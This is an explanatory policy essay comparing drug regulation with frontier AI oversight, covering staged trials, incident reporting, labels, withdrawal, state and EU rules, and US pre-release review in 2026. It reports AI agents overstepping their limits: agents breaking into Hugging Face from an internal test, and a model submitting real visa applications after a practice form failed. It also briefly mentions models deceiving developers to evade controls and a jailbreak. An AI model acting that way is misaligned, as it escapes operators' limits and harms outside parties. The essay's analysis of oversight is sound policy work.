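| Phase I | A few trained staff use the model with little access | Obvious failures in real work | Staff are not typical users |
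| Phase II | Selected customers use it for particular jobs | How well it does those jobs | Trusted customers reveal little about misuse |
| Phase III | Ordinary users receive the old or new model at random | Differences in common harms | Harm to people outside the trial |
| Phase IV | General release with monitoring | Rarer failures and new uses | The release may be irreversible |

Developers already do much of this, but they usually decide for themselves when to move to the next stage. Drug researchers write down in advance what they will measure and which results would make them stop. An AI developer could similarly promise not to expand a trial until an agent had completed 50,000 tasks without an unauthorised action. By the rule of three, that result would give 95% confidence that the rate was below about six in 100,000 for similar tasks, if the tasks were independent and the monitoring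 caught every such action.

The closest equivalent to a drug's dose is how much an agent can do without supervision. At first it might only read files. It could then suggest changes for a person to approve, make the changes itself, and eventually work overnight alongside other agents. Unlike milligrams, these steps do not form a single scale, and harm may not increase smoothly from one step to the next. For example, 1,200 hours of tests on a single agent would not have revealed what 1,200 agents could do together in an hour.

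In a drug trial, the patients bear most of the risk, so researchers can limit the danger by enrolling fewer people. This doesn't work as well for AI, because an agent under test can harm outsiders, as Hugging Face found. An AI trial needs a representative sample of tasks as well as people, since a model that safely answers a programmer's questions may be dangerous when it runs the programmer's server.

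Control groups are easier to carry over from drug trials. The developer can give users the old or new model at random without telling them which they have. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but mostly learned whether people liked it. To study misuse, researchers can ask volunteers to attempt a harmless version of a dangerous task, giving half the model and the other half only a search engine. The difference in their results shows how much the model helps.

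However, comparing the two groups reveals only harms to the people in them. If the new model is better at writing scam emails, the victims could be outside both groups, and users in both groups might report being equally satisfied.

Researchers also need an endpoint, the outcome that decides whether a trial has succeeded. For a common failure such as inventing facts, the endpoint could be how often it happens. Testers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a model causes one, so they measure something else, such as its ability to break into computers. Drug regulators similarly accept surrogate endpoints such as tumour growth. Carpenter and Ezell report that in some areas of medicine, most or all new drugs now gain approval this way.

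Medical researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrank went on to live longer. There is no record of AI catastrophes that would show whether a model's score on a hacking test predicts serious harm, so a regulator would have to work out which abilities a serious attack requires and infer the danger from whether the model has them.

Drug trials measure benefits as well as risks, so the FDA can approve a toxic cancer drug because it knows what patients gain. An AI regulator that knew only a model's risks could not tell whether they were worth taking. The AI Now Institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether the systems work. Developers of general-purpose models rarely promise a specific, testable benefit.

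### Where staged release breaks down

A Phase III drug trial can take years, while a frontier model may have a successor within months. AI trials can be much faster because a popular model handles more conversations in a day than a drug trial has patients. Faster trials help with failures that appear immediately, but not with harms that take time, such as people becoming dependent on a chatbot or criminals learning to use a model well.

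An AI model can also be dangerous before any outsider has access to it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unsuccessful drug can sit on a shelf with little risk that someone will steal and use it. An unreleased model, by contrast, may attract thieves, and it may act on its own if the company runs it as an agent. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring approval before release would not have applied to that model.

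The FDA has 30 days to review a planned drug trial before the first human dose. A regulator could require similar notice before a developer runs highly capable agents without their usual safeguards, and could halt the test if the containment looked weak. The 30-day review is a better precedent for such tests than the FDA's final decision on whether a company may sell a drug.

Salvador's plan would begin even earlier, requiring developers to get authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. He based it mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft types. Developers would have to provide a timetable, estimates of how the model's abilities would grow, and evidence of security. During training, the regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them. The developer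 could deploy the model only after those experiments succeeded.

One of the five challenges Salvador identifies is that a developer could use the model internally without permission. This would be easier to hide than flying an aircraft without permission, because the company can run the model inside its own data centre.

Unlike a pill, which can be taken only once, stolen model weights can be copied to many machines and run without their safeguards. A theft could therefore make a model in the equivalent of Phase I available worldwide overnight.

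Staged release also provides little evidence about misuse by a few people. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 500 million people would include about 500 of them. The small trial is much safer, but a year of it without an attack would be almost no evidence about what those 500 would do. Selecting trustworthy users makes the trial safer still and even less informative about attackers. Red-teamers can imitate attackers, but a few dozen professionals may not think of everything that 500 determined people would try.

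### Surveillance with a developer's logs

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a drug, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can count every use.

Suppose a developer's logs show that a new model took a forbidden action in 40 of 8 million agent tasks, compared with 20 of 10 million for the old one. The rates are five and two per million, so the new model did this 2.5 times as often. The developer can then check whether the new model received riskier tasks. It can also search old logs for a problem nobody had thought of at the time, as Anthropic did when it searched its transcripts for attacks on real systems, whereas doctors cannot go back and check last year's patients for a symptom nobody recorded.

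Logs record what the model did but often not what happened next. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong advice about a medicine, the conversation will not include any later visit to hospital. A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no logs from people who run it themselves, and some business customers do not let the developer keep logs of their use.

Privacy is another obstacle, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes. The FDA's Sentinel system handles a similar problem by leaving medical records with insurers and health systems, which run the FDA's queries and send back summary results. An AI regulator could likewise send all developers the same program for detecting failures and receive only the totals.

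However, the insurers that search their records for Sentinel do not make the drugs, whereas an AI developer would be counting its own failures. To check the results, a regulator could send independent reviewers to examine a random sample of conversations, or secretly plant some failures to see how many the developer found. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA analyses companies' drug data itself and sometimes challenges their conclusions.

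Reports from the public could reveal some harms that logs miss. Carpenter and Ezell mention that the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee has called for an adverse event reporting system, with the FDA's as a reference point. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from a group of experts, also recommended such reporting so that governments could monitor harm after release and update their rules.

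Jessica Dai and colleagues proposed a version for AI called aggregated individual reporting in 2025. People who interact with a particular AI system could report when something seemed wrong, and analysts would combine the reports to look for patterns. One job applicant who suspects that a hiring program treated her unfairly has little evidence, but if 300 applicants complain and most of them are women over 50, investigators have a specific pattern to test.

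These reports would have the same weaknesses as drug reports, plus another. Patients usually know which drug they took, but people harmed by AI may not know which model was responsible, or even that a model was involved. The AI Now Institute points out that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people without telling them.

A useful report would therefore need the model's name and version, the tools it could use, what happened and how serious the harm was. The person reporting often could not supply the details about the model and its tools, so the company using the model would have to. Carpenter and Ezell expect common standards to take considerable time and investment, judging by the many decades medicine has needed.

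A drug company can report an adverse event without admitting that its drug caused it. AI regulators could adopt a similar rule immediately, and developers might then report incidents earlier and more often, particularly if they expected lawsuits.

### Withdrawing a model

If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it faster and more completely than a company can recall a drug. In 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover the poisonous sulfanilamide. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, without having to visit any users.

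Suddenly withdrawing an AI model could disrupt services that depend on it. For example, a hospital might lose the tool it uses to summarise patient records in the middle of a working day. Keeping an older version available reduces this risk, if that version doesn't have the same fault. Deciding to withdraw a model may also take much longer than switching it off, so a regulator could ask developers to specify in advance which findings would make them do so.

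Recalling open weights is mostly impossible. The developer can close its download page, websites can delete their copies, and law-abiding companies may stop using the model. But anyone else with a copy can keep using it, including the people the recall is meant to stop. They can also copy the file indefinitely, whereas the remaining supply of a recalled drug eventually runs out or expires.

Permission to publish a model's weights is like a drug approval that nobody can revoke, so regulators have good reason to demand stronger evidence first. They could require the developer to offer the model on its own computers for several months before publishing the weights. That would reveal many of the common failures but less about what people could do after removing the safeguards, so testers would also have to remove them and measure what the altered model could do.

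### Labels and system cards

The system card is the closest thing AI has to a drug label. A drug label has a fixed format, so a doctor can find the same kinds of information about each drug, but AI developers choose what to put in a system card. Carpenter and Ezell describe developers' documentation and disclosure as inconsistent and incomplete.

Many results in system cards come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show how often a customer should expect problems in ordinary use. An AI label could list the rate of each common failure per 100,000 replies and the settings in which the developer measured it. OpenAI's comparison of forecast and actual rates for GPT-5.4 already resembles a drug label's table of adverse reactions.

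The label could also include contraindications, such as a warning not to let the model send payments without a person's approval. Like Europe's risk management plans for drugs, it could list missing information. For example, a developer might have plenty of data on short conversations in English and almost none on agents that work for days. The developer would need to update the label whenever it changed the model, because old rates could quickly become misleading.

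Drug labels are useful partly because doctors read them when choosing treatments for patients. Most chatbot users have no such adviser and will not read a long technical document. A company choosing a model for its payroll system would have more reason to read one.

In the United States, doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label. Salvador's plan for AI includes a stricter document than a drug label, called a deployment card. It would set the conditions under which the developer could legally deploy the model and the safety measures that would have to continue after deployment.

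### The case for approval and the case against it

Supporters of approval argue that companies test more thoroughly when a regulator can reject their products. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies follow the FDA's testing rules because they need the results to gain approval. Even a company with a profitable drug on the market wants to keep the agency's trust, because its future profits depend on drugs that still need approval. Massengill had no such reason to test sulfanilamide for toxicity. A regulator with the same power over AI could have required OpenAI to test its GPT-4o update for sycophancy.

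The AI Now Institute adds that the approval process produces knowledge about drugs. Before the FDA existed, outsiders knew little about what drug companies were selling. Companies now have to submit many internal documents, which the agency reworks for public release. Doctors, insurers and whistleblowers can then help find problems that the FDA missed.

In *Safe Before Sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argue that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe before release, so that the public does not discover the dangers afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite them on whether companies that build on a model should also need approval. Salvador thinks frontier AI is fairly well suited to an approval system because developers follow similar steps and train few such models.

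Critics reply that delay can also lead to deaths. If a new model can find security flaws in hospital software, a longer review gives attackers more time to find those flaws by other means. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public is likely to blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice a flaw left open by a slow review. In medicine, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay useful products, discourage investment and help foreign competitors.

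Approval may also protect large companies from competition, since they can more easily afford the tests and lawyers. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may be feasible only where a few firms dominate, so a regulator might come to prefer an industry with few competitors. Salvador lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the supporters of approval, which a sceptic could take as evidence that it would suit their companies.

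Critics can also argue that approving a general-purpose model makes little sense. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, whereas a developer may release a model without knowing most of its uses. The public could mistake approval of the model for a promise that it is safe for every use.

The objection about delay is strong against trials that last years, but weaker against a short hold for a particular test or a system that gives security teams early access while a review continues. Requiring approval only for the most expensive models would spare most small companies, but it would miss dangerous changes that someone could make cheaply to an existing model. The objection about undefined uses is strongest against a single yes-or-no decision. A regulator could avoid much of it by approving levels of access, such as letting a model read bank records but not transfer money.

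Carpenter and Ezell suggest starting with lighter rules and learning from them, as drug regulators did. They acknowledge that this could go badly if the worst harm comes first. Congress strengthened the drug laws in 1938 after more than 100 deaths, and the first AI catastrophe could be much larger.

### How the FDA is handling generative AI

The FDA is trying to adapt its methods to medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to MedTech Dive, it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none that used generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that most AI devices reached the market because the company showed they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This comparison is reasonable for a slightly better program for reading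 X-rays, but much less so for a model that can do things its predecessor could not.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about what to do instead. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The FDA is therefore considering tests of competence, loosely based on how authorities assess doctors without testing them on every possible patient.

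A company would first run benchmarks, which could cover medical knowledge, communication and safety, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists several options for this second step, including tests on past patients' data, clinical studies and shadow deployment, in which a device processes real cases but nobody acts on its answers. Shadow deployment resembles OpenAI's deployment simulation but uses current cases.

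Passing an exam is stronger evidence of a doctor's ability than of a model's. A doctor who can diagnose a rare heart disease in an exam question can almost certainly still do so if the question is reworded. Angell and colleagues found that language models are less consistent when questions are paraphrased, so an AI exam would need many variations of each question. Supervised practice may be a better part of medical training to copy, because junior doctors gain independence gradually while someone more experienced watches.

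The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose foundation model it is built on. This largely solves the problem of defining the product, since a device that drafts radiology reports, for example, has a clear purpose. It also puts responsibility on a device maker that may know little about the underlying model. Provider groups want developers, not doctors, to be accountable for a device's safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

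The developer of a foundation model used in a medical device could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to a gel capsule maker sharing its formula with the agency but not with the drug companies that buy its capsules. However, an AI developer may update or retire a model that a device depends on, whereas a capsule maker's customers can keep using the old formula.

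Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. Since 2020, the FDA has also accepted companies' plans for changing an AI device and testing those changes. Frontier AI regulators could use similar plans to decide which updates need a new review.

The FDA's proposed measure of risk would suit frontier AI too. It combines how independently a device acts with how serious an error would be. A program that gives general advice about diet would rank low, and one that changes a patient's insulin dose by itself would rank high. This measure would have flagged the danger of letting Claude Haiku 4.5 submit forms to the police, which a measure based on computing power could easily have missed. The FDA has not yet said how much evidence each level of risk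 would require.

The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says the testing proposals seem to fit existing procedures, while the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. If so, the FDA could find it easier to relax its tests than to require the monitoring that would justify relaxing them.

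The FDA's TEMPO pilot already allows some digital devices to reach patients before authorisation, but the companies must collect and report data from real use. *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses. The first participant, in July 2026, was a Dexcom programme that helps people monitor their blood sugar. Another is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, according to MedTech Dive.

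The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four medical areas, and will consider the danger to patients and the quality of each company's data collection plan. The exemption applies only when a company offers its device through a particular Medicare payment programme, which rewards measurable improvements in health. The regulator therefore knows who is selling the device, what it is for and which outcome should improve. When a frontier model is released for general use, a regulator would know only who is selling it.

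TEMPO has not yet shown whether early use with monitoring is safe. The competence tests are even further from providing evidence, because the FDA has not adopted them. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and then took years to produce the main guidance. More than 500 comments on the new paper give conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA's approach also leaves out ordinary chatbots, the products that most people use, although nearly a quarter of language model users in a study described by MedTech Dive said they had used one for mental health. A lawyer told the publication that most companies with generative AI tools were staying just outside what the FDA regulates. Requiring approval for particular uses can therefore encourage companies to sell the same ability without making a medical claim. A frontier AI regulator would need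 some rules for the general model and others for its most dangerous uses.

### What would have to change

The table sets out what each practice relies on in medicine, and what AI regulators would need in order to use it.

| Practice | What it relies on in medicine | Does frontier AI meet this condition? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | A stable product with a defined use | Mostly not | Approve specific levels of access, and define which updates need review |
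| Review before the first human dose | The regulator knows a trial is coming | Rarely | Require notice of dangerous internal tests, with power to halt them |
| Phased trials | Early participants resemble later ones and bear most of the risk | Partly, for accidents; poorly, for misuse | Set stopping rules, protect outsiders and test separately for misuse |
| Adverse event reports | Patients and doctors know which drug someone took | Often not | Identify the model and version, and create a common reporting form |
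| Searches of health records | Organisations other than the drug maker hold the data | No, because developers hold the logs | Give outsiders a way to check the counts without exposing conversations |
| Withdrawal | Companies can trace stock, and what remains runs out | More than met for hosted models; not for open weights | Set triggers for withdrawal, and demand more evidence before weights become public |
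| Labels | A standard format, official review and expert readers | Only partly | Report rates in ordinary use, gaps in the data and unsafe uses |

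## How best-practice rules and pre-release review have worked so far

A rule telling developers to follow best practices means little unless people agree on what those practices are. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in that agreement at each stage of risk management, from deciding what to examine to reducing the danger, and sorted the unsolved problems by cause. Some arise because researchers disagree about the science, others because AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, and others because companies do what everyone agrees on badly or not at all.

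Scientists don't agree on how to foresee misuse, for example. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods as immature, partly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on the prompt and the tools connected to the model. Lawmakers can require developers to consider foreseeable misuse, but can't give them a reliable way to predict it.

Older safety standards in other industries define risk by the probability and severity of harm. AI companies' safety frameworks instead mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. They often include no estimate of how likely the harm is.

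Documentation is an example of a best practice that is poorly implemented. Developers have had a template for describing a model's intended uses and limits since 2019, but they use such documents unevenly, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This is the kind of problem a legal duty is most likely to solve, because fixing it requires no new science.

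Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems only because researchers haven't studied it closely enough to find more.

### Three sets of rules

The European Union, California and New York have all written rules that rely on developers' own risk management. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. The Code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

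Two state statutes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must assess | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Risk of one incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage | Largely the same as California |
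| What they must publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where necessary; the EU's AI Office gets the full versions | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Largely the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | In use; under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

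All three mainly set a process to follow. In California, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that runs monthly security tests breaks the law if it promised weekly ones, but not if it promised monthly ones. This gives companies a reason to promise little. Publication partly counters this, because outsiders can compare companies' promises.

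The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU Code comes closer to requiring an outcome. A company that signs it must decide whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and must not go ahead if they aren't. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, whereas in drug regulation the FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

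### What a developer has to report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, such as the theft of weights.

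California's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers harm from one of the catastrophic risks in the table. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model also counts, but only if it injures or kills someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. New York's definition is similar.

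These definitions fit catastrophes better than the incidents of 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. California's law would therefore have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, and lawyers could disagree about whether they had.

Federal agencies chose a broader definition in October 2026, in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An event doesn't primarily count as one if an attacker tricked the agent into it. The break-in at Hugging Face easily fits this definition.

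The federal definition also covers a stranger case that Anthropic disclosed that month. One of its models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. A definition that required injury would exclude this case, even though it showed that a model could reach a real government website from a test environment.

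The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not lead to one. If OpenAI had routinely reported such events, its staff might have taken the warnings of May and June more seriously.

Companies' obligations are less clear. The published practices are voluntary, but a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process.

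Reporting deadlines also do not speed up detection. Anthropic did not find July's false tip to the Philadelphia police until late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A 72-hour deadline that began when the company discovered the tip could have shortened only the time between discovery and notification. To speed up discovery, a rule would have to make companies look for incidents, which the federal guidance partly addresses by asking for tamper-resistant logs.

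Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are also the riskiest for the company writing them. A report that records what engineers knew and when could help other developers avoid the same failure, but it could also help a plaintiff win a lawsuit. Because California is already suing OpenAI, company lawyers will probably prefer vaguer reports.

### The American experiment with pre-release review

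The European and state rules let developers decide whether to release a model. In 2026 the US government began to take part in that decision.

After Hassett's remark about drugs in early May, the White House prepared an executive order. According to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026), a leaked draft would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. The National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations. Participation would have been voluntary for developers, and the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

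The White House invited the heads of the leading laboratories to the signing of an order on 21 May, then postponed the event a few hours beforehand. President Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Görgen cites press reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had each spoken to Trump since the previous evening.

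Trump signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It cut early access to at most 30 days. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, explains that classified benchmarks of hacking ability would determine which models the government could ask to see. The order repeats that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

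Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier, and there was a dispute over a suspected jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could not enforce the ban and withdrew both models for everyone.

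Export controls are an odd tool for this purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the controls were designed for goods that move between countries. Anthropic's models stay on American servers, and only access to them crosses a border.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for this, and it shared the participants' names with officials. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the controls. Fable had new restrictions and more often passed requests to a weaker model. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

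By early August, officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for but decided not to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the "trusted partners" with early access would be. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the questions this left unanswered.

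### Whether this is licensing

The administration says the system is voluntary. The June order gives nobody the power to block a release, the export controls have a separate legal basis, and OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6.

Critics reply that a request means something different after the government has forced a competitor's products off the market. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement a licensing system "in disguise". The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the export controls as the mandatory clearance that the order had disclaimed ten days earlier.

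These critics come from different political camps, which makes their complaint harder to dismiss as partisan, but they disagree about the remedy. Conner wants Congress to give presidents temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Londoño thinks pre-approval is a poor way to govern AI even when a proper agency does it.

Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. A June article in Lawfare casts more doubt on the government's motives. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the decision. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If officials singled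 out Anthropic, the episode looks more like retaliation than licensing, which is supposed to apply to everyone.

"Licensing in practice" fairly describes the government's power over model releases, since official orders or requests led two companies to hold back models in a single month. But the process otherwise falls short of licensing, because the White House has shown that it can stop a release without publishing what a company must prove for approval.

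### How it compares with drug approval

The differences are clearest in what a company can find out before and after a decision.

| | FDA drug approval | White House review of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public law, regulations and guidance | Classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework |
| Reasons for decisions | Written, with reviews of approved drugs made public | No detailed public explanation of why the models were unsafe or became safe |
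| Evidence | Laboratory studies and clinical trials, submitted by the company | No public list; verbal evidence in Anthropic's case |
| Appeal | Formal procedures within the agency, then the courts | Private negotiation |

Londoño does not admire the FDA, but he thinks its process at least has to rest on technical grounds tied to specific risks. A drug company facing new controls would at least know which study had failed. Anthropic said it had tested its models with government officials and received assurances that they were safe before the controls arrived. According to Londoño, the government then relied on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation, and the public learned of the alleged jailbreak from the press.

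Companies would also find it harder to go to court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that lets them challenge ordinary federal regulations. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order more generally for relying on executive discretion and bypassing the usual rulemaking.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worried officials most. But just as examiners publish a syllabus and withhold the questions, the government could disclose which abilities it measures, what happens to a model that exceeds the threshold, and how a company can contest the result.

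The American process was also much faster than drug approval, which usually takes most of a year after a company applies. Outsiders cannot tell how much the speed weakened the process, because the government has not published test results from before and after Fable's withdrawal. The new restrictions may have fixed a serious weakness, or they may have made the model less useful without fixing it.

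The review also covers only releases. In the week GPT-5.6 was approved for release, OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face from an internal test.

### Proposals in Congress

Most of the alternatives in Congress would require audits and reporting by law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be among the state laws most affected.

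On 23 July Obernolte introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like California's law, it would require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents, which would make it harder for developers to comply by promising very little.

Under the bill, an outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

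This second check is close to the FDA's standard. The verifier would have to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both. Trials give the FDA much of that information, but an AI verifier would have to rely heavily on judgement.

Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had checked turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its recommended fix. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and a verifier that wants to keep a client may avoid upsetting it. For the annual audits, the bill bars payments that depend on the result.

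The FRONTIER Act also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would unauthorised access to its weights. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, down from 15 days in the June draft.

On 25 June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill that deals only with reporting. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), his AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model evading human oversight or bypassing safeguards. In the most serious cases, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours. Moran hoped that a single-purpose bill would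 pass more easily.

That same day, the House science committee unanimously approved a voluntary national database of AI flaws and a plan for standard templates to document models. These are modest versions of the common system for reporting adverse events and the standard label that drug regulators already have.

On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One has the same main elements as the FRONTIER Act, which are transparency, incident reporting and outside audits.

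According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were considering a stronger draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The government's power to stop a release now lacks a public basis, which such a law could provide. The law would also make that power permanent, as opponents of the May draft feared.

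Illinois may require outside audits of AI developers before the rest of the country does. In May its legislature passed a bill requiring annual independent audits of the largest developers from January 2027, and by July the governor had said he would sign it.

### Why incident counts cannot yet settle the matter

California's law has been in force for 11 months, New York's has not yet taken effect, and the federal review process is six months old. These measures are too new for a useful comparison of incident rates before and after them.

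If serious incidents are rare, another year or two of data would not help much in judging whether a rule works. Suppose they happen twice a year on average. Even if a new rule did nothing, there would be a 41% chance of seeing one or none in the following year, and the rule's supporters would probably attribute that to the rule. If the rule halved the true rate, there would still be a 26% chance of two or more. By the usual statistical standards, it would take roughly 20 years of data on each side of the rule to detect a halving reliably.

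The number of agents and the difficulty of their work would also change greatly over that time. New reporting rules increase the number of reports even if nothing becomes more dangerous, as happened with drug side effects in Germany. A sharp rise in reported AI incidents in 2027 could therefore be a sign that the laws are working.

Investigators can more easily answer smaller questions, such as whether a developer followed its published framework, how long it took to notice an incident, and whether it reported the incident on time. Near-misses are more common than disasters, so studying them could show sooner whether a particular safeguard helps. California's emergency services office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027, but the state's definition might exclude many of the events described here.
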